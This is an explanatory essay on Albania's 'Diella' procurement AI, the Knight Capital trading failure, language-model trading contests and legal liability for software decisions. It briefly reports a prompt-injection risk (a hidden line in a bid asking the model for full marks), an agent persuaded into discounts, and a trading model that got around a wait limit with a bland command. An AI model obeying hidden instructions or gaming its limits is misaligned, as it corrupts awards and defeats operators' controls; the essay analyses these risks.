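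The name Diella now covers both a working chat assistant and a separate, unfinished procurement system, and much of the confusion about what Diella does comes from treating them as one. Lajmifundit's *Po punojmë me Microsoft për një model të Inteligjencës Artificiale* reports that by April 2025 Rama was already describing an AI model for tenders that the government was building with Microsoft. He wanted it to relieve the "army" of officials, tens of thousands by his count, who sit on procurement commissions. The government would own the copyright and sell the system to other countries.

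Despite the announcement, the official documents gave Diella no authority. On 12 September 2025, President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by a decree whose Article 2 also made him responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning", as translated in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Diella was not among the 16 ministers Begaj named three days later. The Albanian Government's list of the cabinet includes Diella only in Rama's entry, as something he is responsible for.

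### Five stages of a tender

A public tender usually begins with a specification, in which the buyer describes what it wants and how it will judge the bids. The buyer then checks whether each bidder is eligible (for instance, whether it has paid its taxes), scores the remaining bids and awards the contract. Losing bidders can appeal.

| Stage | What the government promised | What is known by November 2026 |
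|---|---|---|
| Specification | AI will analyse risks and prepare documents | Planned for 2027 |
| Eligibility | Diella will keep a virtual file on each business, so that bidders needn't collect documents | Announced, with no reported use |
| Scoring | Diella will assess each bid independently | No evidence that it has scored a bid |
| Award | Diella will award all public tenders | No evidence of an automated award |
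| Appeal | Losing bidders will be able to check the whole process by hand | A promise about the future system |

The earliest promises were the boldest. According to the Greek news site Reporter, Rama said that Diella would manage and award every public tender. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) described its main task as overseeing tenders by "independently and objectively assessing each submission". MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* qualified this, saying that the government would not delegate procurement to Diella exclusively. Rama set out the newer plans for documents and business files in November 2026, when he presented a centralised purchasing system, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*.

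In a speech given no later than May 2026 and reported in Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had just approved them, and that construction could now begin. About eight months after the announcement, therefore, nobody had built the system that was supposed to award the tenders. NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports his target of finishing the reform by 2027. In remarks published no later than November 2026 in 24 Orë's *Rama*, he called a tender run wholly by AI complicated and said that work on it was continuing.

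People almost certainly still award the contracts. An unannounced trial is possible, but the government has publicised Diella so eagerly that it is unlikely to have kept a successful trial quiet.

### Can anyone bribe a program?

Rama's case for Diella is that it "never sleeps", needs no pay and "has no personal interests", as MIR Online quotes him. A bribe works by giving an official something he wants, so it would not work on a program, which has no desires.

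This has some merit at the scoring stage. If three officials mark the quality of bids in private, a bidder can pay one of them to mark a rival down. A program that applies the same rule to every bid removes that opportunity. It can also log each step, creating a record that a dishonest committee would not want to keep. Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London quoted by MIR Online, thinks a tool that might reduce corruption is worth exploring.

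A bidder who can't bribe the scoring program can still bribe the official who sets the tender's criteria. Suppose a ministry wants laptops for schools, and an official requires a certificate that only one importer holds. That importer will win the contract even if the program scores every bid correctly. Telegrafi's *Rama* reports the prime minister's own figures, which put single-bid tenders at about 23% of Albanian contracts, against a European Union average of 32.3%. Many of these tenders may be honest, but in each of them even an excellent scoring program could only accept or reject the one bid it received.

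The scoring rule can decide a tender too, even if several firms compete. Let w be the weight given to price. A common kind of rule is

Score = w × 100 × (lowest price ÷ bidder's price) + (1 − w) × quality mark

Firm A offers the laptops for €1,000,000 and gets a quality mark of 70 out of 100. Firm B asks €1,150,000 and gets 90.

| Weight on price | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0 | 88.5 | B |
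| 60% | 88.0 | 88.2 | B |
| 70% | 91.0 | 87.9 | A |

All three weights look reasonable, so an official who knows that a friend's firm is cheap and mediocre can choose 70% to help it win, and the arithmetic will still be correct.

If Diella keeps a virtual file on every business, firms will have a reason to bribe the clerks who can edit those files. A clerk could make a firm eligible by deleting its tax debt, or shut out a rival by adding one. Although the model can't take a bribe, bidders write the documents it reads, and one of them might manipulate it by hiding a line in a 300-page bid that asks for full marks. In the negotiation competition led from MIT, one entrant won the most value with a similar disguised instruction.

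Last, a contractor who builds or maintains the system, and can edit its instructions or replace the model behind it, can affect every tender at once, whereas a bribed commission affects only its own. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, warns that the software "opens the gates to corruption on a new scale". Nobody had built the system when this was written, but the reasoning seems right to me. Centralised purchasing has the same drawback, because there are fewer officials to bribe and more to gain from bribing each one. Publishing the code and requiring two people to approve any change would reduce the risk. The government's copyright may make this easier, though it presumably doesn't cover the underlying model.

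### The agency behind Diella

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) are investigating tenders at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella. They accuse its former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy of favouring certain companies through unlawful tender criteria, and others of intimidating competing firms into withdrawing their appeals. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that SPAK has seized assets worth €40 million from five of the accused.

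These accusations have not led to convictions. Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors consider a key figure, told a court that he had never taken part in tenders or profited from them, according to 24 Orë's *GJKKO lë në fuqi masën e “arrestit me burg”*. Albeu does not link the case to the contract for Diella.

The alleged methods are nonetheless a good test of Rama's argument. If the prosecutors are right, the suspects rigged the criteria before the bids came in and silenced the losing bidders afterwards. A program that scored bids fairly would not have hindered either step, but a public log of who wrote each criterion and of every appeal that a firm withdrew might have.

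### A minister who isn't one

The constitutional objection, as DW reports it, is that Article 100 requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, somebody who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), the opposition Democratic Party also argued that the president had exceeded his powers, because only parliament can create a ministry.

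In a video shown to parliament on 18 September 2025, the government used the avatar to reply that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", and to add, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). This reply about biology doesn't answer the objection about responsibility, which is that a minister has to be somebody whom parliament can question and voters can blame.

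Thirty-nine opposition members took the decrees to the Constitutional Court, which rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court did not rule on the merits. The court held that the disputed clauses addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule it could review, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers.

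The government therefore won, but the court's reasoning contradicted the original announcement. The court found that Diella is a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, and that the decrees had not appointed it to the cabinet. In a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it added that Diella isn't a ministry either. In the court's view, the rules on who may be a minister didn't apply to Diella because it wasn't a minister.

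Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the court to decide the case on its merits, and argued that the government can't dismiss calling software a minister as a question of image, because the office requires a person who answers for decisions. On public honesty, I find their argument more persuasive than the majority's approach, though the majority may well be right about what the decrees legally did.

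The court also set out limits for AI in public administration, which Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises. Technology can't create, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official. Institutions must keep human oversight and be able to suspend a system if somebody may have manipulated its data. Responsibility always stays with the official or body that holds the power. One judge agreed with the result but objected that the court had gone beyond what the parties asked, so it's uncertain how firmly these remarks will bind a future government. If courts follow them, Diella could recommend a winner, but an official would have to make the award and be responsible for it.

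That would also limit a danger described by an observer's joke in the Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister*: "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha, who says officials used her face and voice for the avatar without her consent, is suing the government rather than the avatar.

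### What a losing bidder would need

In November 2026 Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that the process would not end "on Diella's screen" and that losing bidders could check every page of it manually. Letting them check is much better than asking them to trust the software, but a bidder who reads every page may learn what each firm submitted without learning why one of them won.

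In the laptop tender with a 60% weight on price, Firm A lost by 88.0 to 88.2. It would have won if Firm B's quality mark had been 89 instead of 90. Firm A therefore needs to see the mark each bid received on each criterion and the passages in the bids that justified it. An explanation the model writes afterwards is a poor substitute, because it may sound sensible but have little to do with how the model reached the mark.

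It also needs records of the specification (with the date and author of every change), the company files as they stood that day, the model's exact version and instructions, and any mark that a person corrected by hand. An expert could then score the bids again, provided the old version of the model was still available. If 20 repeat runs gave B quality scores ranging from 86 to 93, the ministry would have awarded more than a million euros largely by chance.

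Finally, Firm A needs the name of an official who had the power to make the award and can still cancel it, and the ministry should not sign the contract until the appeal is over. Somebody independent of Prime Minister Rama should hear the appeal, because the decree makes him responsible for how Diella functions, and a complaint that it malfunctioned is therefore a complaint about him.

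## Automated trading, from Knight Capital to language models

Trading firms have let software spend their money for decades, usually without anyone approving each order. A program can send hundreds of orders while a person reads one, so firms set limits in advance and rely on other programs to enforce them. In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, largely because its limits were not linked to the program that sent its orders. More recently, language models have begun trading with real money, and most of those in public contests have lost money.

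### From signal to record

A trading system usually has five parts. The signal is a reason to trade, such as a forecast that a share price will rise or an instruction from a customer. The order generator turns the signal into specific orders. Risk checks compare each order with the firm's limits, a connection to the exchange sends the orders that pass, and a record stores the resulting trades and positions.

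Suppose a program predicts that a $50 share will rise, and the firm wants to buy 10,000. One large order might push the price up, so the order generator splits the purchase into 100 orders of 100 shares each. The risk checks confirm that the firm can afford each order. As the exchange reports the purchases, the record has to give the order generator the number of shares already bought so that it stops at 10,000, and this is the step at which Knight's system failed.

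### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The fullest account of its failure on 1 August 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The failure began in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had added up the shares Power Peg traded and stopped it once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on Power Peg would not stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

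In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that "yes" would start only the new code. On 27 July Knight began installing the update a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

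On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares and Power Peg bought 100 at a time, it should have stopped after five purchases, but without the counter it kept buying. SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, in response to 212 customer orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS.

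Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that matched no customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account, but its monitoring program, PMON, couldn't stop orders, sent no alerts and didn't display the limit.

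Knight's technicians then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the reused setting, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended shares in 80 companies, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning. Together these positions were more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed that limit in under a second, so a limit connected to the order flow could have shut down the faulty trading almost immediately. Knight already had a shutdown of this kind for certain strategies of one of its trading groups.

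The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had lost, and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Other investors were also affected, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some people paid too much and others sold at a favourable price. A trading fault can also lead to a dispute over whether the trades should stand, as it did in a case involving Quoine, a crypto exchange in Singapore.

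### Working parts in a failing system

Most of the components did what Knight had built them to do.

| Part | What it did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no setting | Started the code attached to it | The same code on all eight servers |
| Order records | Registered that customers' orders were complete | A message telling SMARS to stop |
| Error emails | Reported the fault before the market opened | Somebody assigned to read them |
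| PMON | Showed the growing positions, with some delay | A connection that could block orders |

Power Peg is the exception, since it had been broken for seven years. But testing Knight's everyday trading before the update would not have exposed the fault, because that trading did not use Power Peg.

Like Seymour Cash, the manager agent in Anthropic's office shop, PMON had no connection to the software that carried out the transactions.

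Leftover functions may be more dangerous in a system built around an agent. Power Peg could start only if a particular setting reached an outdated server, but an agent chooses among all the tools its harness offers. If a firm forgets to disconnect an old payment tool, the agent may select it whenever its description fits the task.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send faulty orders, and it gave its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning program from the market.

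### The market access rule

Knight's failure broke Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010 and which had applied to Knight for about a year. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the rule covers brokers that can trade securities directly on an exchange, including those that give their customers this access. The SEC (2013) announced the Knight settlement as its first enforcement action under the rule.

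The rule requires a broker's software to check orders before they reach the market. The software must reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers generally have to keep control of these checks. The National Law Review reports that a broker may hand control of specific regulatory checks to a client only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to carry them out and isn't trading for its own account.

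Suppose a broker gives a client a limit of $1 million. Before each order, its software checks that

positions + unfilled orders + new order ≤ $1,000,000

The client's program then develops a fault and sends the same order, for 200 shares at $50, ten times a second. Each order is worth $10,000, so the client's exposure grows by $100,000 a second.

| Check before each order | When the orders stop | Exposure by then |
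|---|---|---|
| At most $50,000 per order | Never | $270 million after 45 minutes |
| At most $1 million in total, from trade reports that arrive 30 seconds late | After 40 seconds | $4 million |
| At most $1 million in total, including unfilled orders | After 10 seconds | $1 million |
| At most 10 identical orders in a row | After 1 second | $100,000 |

If the client lost 7% of the value of its position, about the proportion Knight lost, the $1 million limit would keep the loss to $70,000. The size check alone would not limit the loss because every order is small. Similarly, a limit on total spending would catch a purchasing agent that splits one large order into two.

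The rule also makes a broker's chief executive answerable for its controls. The broker has to review them at least once a year, and the chief executive has to certify that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the body that supervises US brokers, says that this certification is based on periodic tests of the controls.

Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this was an unintended drafting error. Correcting the sentence wouldn't have prevented the loss, because the reviews behind the certificate never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. They mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that these worked.

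A credit limit applies to a language model's orders as it does to anyone else's. But the rule requiring such limits covers securities brokers. In the first big public trading contest between language models, the models sent their orders to a crypto exchange, so the rule presumably didn't protect the money.

FINRA also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms at a broker to register. It's unclear how this would apply to a trading agent, whose behaviour can change a great deal when somebody rewrites one sentence of its instructions.

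### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena is a contest run by the startup Nof1 in which language models trade with real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025 after 17 days. Six models each got $10,000, the same instructions and the same data on six cryptocurrencies, but no news. Every two or three minutes, the harness showed each model current prices and the state of its account, and the model could open a position, close one or wait, without human approval.

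The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rising or falling. The contracts also allow leverage, which means taking a position several times larger than the money in the account.

In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and bet on a rise in bitcoin with a position worth about $67,000. It set a profit target 2.8% above the purchase price and a stop 1.5% below it. The harness then prompted the model 443 times over nearly 16 hours, and each time the model kept to its plan. When bitcoin reached the target, the software automatically closed the position for a profit of about $1,840. The 2.8% rise increased the account by 18%, and a 1.5% fall would have reduced it by 10%.

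The final results come from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

Together the six models lost 28% of their money. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, more than 40% of the profit it would otherwise have made. Gemini traded the most, 238 times, but its $1,331 in fees made up less than a quarter of its loss.

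Fees had been an even bigger problem in trial runs, when the models made many quick trades for tiny gains. Nof1 responded by telling them to trade less often and in larger positions, and by introducing leverage. This probably reduced fees as a share of each trade, but it also made the results depend on fewer, riskier bets.

The next contest, Season 1.5, ran for two weeks from 20 November 2025. ThinkAdvisor (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, describes eight models trading US technology stocks in four versions of the contest. Each model had $10,000 in each version. One version encouraged defensive trading, another allowed high leverage, and a third let the models see how their rivals were doing. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the combined $320,000 shrank by about a third. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the models traded tokens that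 track the stocks rather than the stocks themselves, and these tokens may be harder to buy and sell at a good price.

Grok 4.20 did best, gaining about 35% in the version that showed rivals' results and 12% across all four versions. It made 158 trades in that version, while Qwen, the previous winner, made 1,418 with the same instructions, up from 43 in the first season. Sina reported in late November 2026 that Season 2, which will test a model of Nof1's own, had not begun.

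Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that language models can't really make money by themselves and need sophisticated software and data around them even to have a chance. His company is building a system for creating trading agents, so he has reason to stress the software but little reason to understate what the agents can do.

### Luck, skill and a rising market

On 27 October, a week before the first season ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. If the contest had ended then, it would have been famous as proof that language models can trade. Qwen lost almost 40% of its balance over the next week but still won the contest.

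Some arithmetic shows how little a short contest can establish. Suppose an agent is good enough to beat the market by 5 percentage points a year, and chance moves its yearly result by about 20 points in either direction. Skill grows in proportion to time and the effect of chance only with its square root. Over two weeks the agent's skill is therefore worth about 0.2 points, while chance moves the result by about 3.9. After T years, skill divided by chance is

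(5 × T) ÷ (20 × √T) = 0.25 × √T

This reaches 2, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after 64 years. Leveraged cryptocurrency is far more volatile than the portfolio in this example. An agent can reach the threshold sooner by making many small, unrelated bets, but six cryptocurrencies that tend to rise and fall together offer few of them.

A trading contest with enough models will usually have at least one that makes a profit, even if each is unlikely to. If each of eight models has a 30% chance of ending in profit, and their results are independent, at least one will do so about 94% of the time. The blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two.

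The direction of the market can also look like skill. Analysts separate the two by splitting an agent's return, after subtracting what cash would have earned, into parts:

return = alpha + beta × market return + chance

Beta measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the part of its return that its choices added. If the market rises 12% and an agent keeps 80% of its money in an index fund, it makes about 9.6% without choosing any stocks. In Alpha Arena's first season, Claude rarely bet on falling prices while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did, so their ranking may partly reflect how bitcoin's price moved during those 17 days. Sina points out that the season included no comparison with simply holding bitcoin.

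Longer live tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days and found that models ranked highly as chat assistants did not necessarily trade well. That is useful to a firm tempted to pick the most popular model, but nobody can repeat the test on a newer model under the same 50 days of live trading.

These public results may also leave out the best trading agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in ThinkAdvisor's report that anyone whose agent begins to beat the market will keep quiet about it. This is a reasonable caution against concluding that no agent can trade, but it gives an operator no reason to trust a particular agent. The large firms in the same report still keep a person involved when real money is at stake.

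### Thousands of agents with real money

The largest live record comes from researchers at the company DX Research Group. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 days of trading in early 2026 on 3,505 accounts that customers funded with their own cryptocurrency. Each account had an agent, and all the agents ran on the same Qwen model. About every five minutes, an agent could wait, or buy or sell any of 12 "memecoins", tokens whose value depends mostly on jokes and publicity. Customers used sliders to set their agent's risk level and other preferences, and could add written instructions.

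Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Customers together still withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they deposited, so the larger accounts must have either lost a much smaller share of their value than the typical account or traded with only part of their money.

The fees were extreme, at 2.3% for each purchase or sale. An agent that bought a token and sold it again needed a price rise of about 4.8% to break even. At unchanged prices, fifteen such round trips with the whole balance would have cost half the money. The contest therefore shows that these agents traded too much for a market with such high fees, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do in a market with low fees.

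The thousands of accounts amounted to far fewer independent tests. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. A firm that runs many agents on one model may think it has spread its risk when its agents are all taking the same position.

Barton and colleagues also followed a second platform from June to August 2026, where most agents traded with pretend money at live prices. Fees were much lower there, but the agents still lost money. In one week 15% of them were ahead, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. But the agents' results also looked better than they would have in real trading, because the pretend trading ignored some costs that real traders pay.

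The harness influenced which coins the agents bought. It displayed the three coins that had risen most, and agents bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which it didn't display, although the two were otherwise much alike. Whoever decided to show only three coins had therefore unintentionally made part of the investment decision.

### Trading teams and their backtests

Some developers divide the work among agents with roles like those in an investment firm. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes two such frameworks, TradingAgents and FinCon, whose roles include analyst, trader and risk manager. In such a team, one analyst might read news about a company and another its price history. The trader combines their findings into a proposed order, and the risk manager considers whether the order is too large.

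*When Agents Trade* (2025) tested several systems in live markets, including a bigger team in which 16 specialised agents pass their findings to two managers. A different system, DeepFundAgent, had the most consistent results, gaining 8.61% on Tesla shares and 9.45% on shares in the drug company BioMarin. The paper concludes that language models can trade profitably in real time, but two gains over a short period could also be due to luck.

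Information gathering is easy to divide among agents, and the financial-analysis teams that Kim and colleagues tested did well at it. Using an agent as risk manager is a weaker idea, because a persuasive colleague can talk it into approving a bad trade, as Claudius talked Cash into discounts. The checks in the market access rule rely on arithmetic, so persuasion can't change their results. A firm can use both the agent and the checks, provided the agent can't waive the checks.

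Developers usually test these systems with a backtest, which replays past prices and news and calculates what the agent would have earned. This is quick and repeatable, but an agent can do well for reasons other than skill. For example, suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 16:00, the company announces excellent results at 16:05, and the shares open at $106 the next morning. A backtest that matches news to prices by date lets the agent read the announcement and buy at $100, although a real trader would have paid $106.

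Wang measured this and other distortions in the US stock market.

| Source of error | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News timing | A simple rule for trading on earnings headlines | +0.32% per trade with news matched by date; −0.07% with the true publication time |
| Memory | GPT-5.6 Luna, given no data, recalled how stocks moved in 2022 | Right direction 75% of the time, against 53% for always giving the more common one |
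| Choice of stocks | Holding 56 of today's large companies through 2020 | +40.1%, against +17.2% for an S&P 500 fund |
| Chance | The same model run twice with different random seeds | Results 5.2 points apart on average |

Choosing the wrong stocks for a test is an easy mistake to overlook. Today's largest companies are past winners, so any agent that picks from them in a replay of 2020 starts with an advantage.

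Wang built a backtest that reveals each headline only after it was published and can hide company names. In 91 runs of six models, none achieved a statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to broad investing styles, such as growth stocks, explained 78% of the median run's return. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent, as the hand-written strategy had in CEO-Bench. Two of the models earned just as much when they traded without headlines or with another company's headlines.

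The lack of significant alpha is only weak evidence that the agents had no skill, because a year of trading is rarely enough to prove a modest edge. A better test, because it uses many decisions per run, compared each decision with trading a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 would mean no skill, and Wang concludes that they did no better than chance. The six models were small or mid-sized, so the result doesn't cover the strongest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra.

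### Limits in the prompt and limits on the order

The agents in Wang's study were much better at following a rule than at picking stocks. GPT-5.6 Luna received a one-sentence instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets. In all six comparisons, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell, by 30.3 percentage points on average, and its largest loss was smaller.

Barton and colleagues' results were less encouraging. Their agents typically used fivefold leverage on both the calmest coins and coins almost six times as volatile. Some instructions required an agent to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before the exchange forcibly closed the position. The agents that did this calculation chose positions of the same size as before. Their positions were also forcibly closed more often, in 5.8% of cases compared with 1.2%, perhaps because agents planning aggressive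 trades were more likely to do the calculation.

These findings are compatible because the cash rule specified what the agent should hold, whereas the calculation provided a fact and left the decision open. Agents on Barton and colleagues' platform also generally followed customers who specified a leverage figure.

An agent can follow the wording of a clear rule and still defeat its purpose. In a trial before Alpha Arena, Nof1 allowed a model to wait no more than three times in a row. To get around the limit, the model issued a command to change its trading plan, gave a bland reason, and went back to waiting.

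Barton and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to be in the software that handles the order. That software could set each coin's maximum leverage according to its recent volatility. If leverage of five is acceptable for the calmest sixth of the positions, keeping the same risk in the most volatile sixth would limit leverage to about 0.9, which means no borrowing.

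## Who answers in law for a decision made by software

Courts have generally treated software as a tool of whoever uses it, so the operator usually answers for what it does, including any losses from a bad trading order. This is simple for outsiders but can be hard on an operator that bought the model, the harness and the purchasing software from three other companies. Lawmakers have added special rules for decisions about people, such as dismissals and loan refusals.

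### Ten bitcoin for one ether

In 2017 Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had somebody to trade with. On 13 April it changed some passwords but forgot to make a related change to its pricing program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether and bitcoin. Over the next six days the remaining orders ran down.

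B2C2, a trading firm, set its prices with software that used the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that there might be too few orders, so he had given the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether to keep it running. The fallback took effect on 19 April, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The shortage of orders also caused the exchange's software to treat two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the usual price, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

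In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice online reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that this notice had never become part of the contract.

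Quoine therefore relied on the law of mistake, under which a party can sometimes escape a contract if it was mistaken about a term and the other side knew. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour could be traced to his choices. The court asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions.

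The majority also took into account anything the programmer or the firm learned before the trade. A firm that discovers its program is profiting from somebody's mistake, and leaves it running for that reason, can't rely on the programmer's earlier innocence. The majority doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but both programs had produced prices as they were designed to.

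Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That was easy to answer, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". The majority thought his test was artificial, since both sides had agreed to trade without anyone reviewing the terms.

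Mance's result seems fairer, because B2C2 had done nothing to earn a gain of about 3,080 bitcoin. But the majority's rule gives traders more certainty, which matters when software can resell a purchase immediately. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that a court could refuse to undo a trade if undoing it would harm an innocent third party, and nobody had claimed that it would here.

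The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to a language model. A developer can often make a model's output repeatable by removing the randomness, but still won't have chosen the particular price it quotes. It's also unclear who would count as the programmer, since one company trained the model, another wrote the harness and an employee of the operator wrote the instructions. The trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might "have a mind of its own".

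Suppose a supplier's agent offers laptops at €12 instead of €1,200, and a buyer's agent orders 100. Under the majority's approach, a court would have to find a person on the buyer's side who expected to profit from such errors. Under Mance's, the buyer would probably have to give up its €118,800 gain, because anybody reading the order would recognise the mistake. The case would be harder if the buyer's agent had written in its log, "this looks like a pricing error, so I should order quickly". Neither judgment settles whether that sentence counts as the buyer's knowledge.

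*Quoine* was decided by Singapore's highest court, so it binds the lower courts there, and courts elsewhere may find it persuasive. It establishes that two programs can make a binding contract without any person knowing its terms. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has force only in countries that enact it, includes an optional rule closer to Mance's view. Under that rule, a party can't rely on an automated action if that party should have realised that the other could not reasonably have expected the action.

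### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* involved much less money. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused a refund.

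In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The defence would have been weak even if Moffatt had spoken to a person, because companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers on their behalf.

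Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. His figures contain two ten-dollar errors, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been 670.88.

Moffatt won because the airline had failed to take reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, so the decision doesn't make a company liable for every false statement its software produces. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it had taken reasonable care, though Rivers didn't specify how much care would be enough. He also didn't know how the chatbot worked, because the airline provided no information about it, and the chatbot may not have used a language model.

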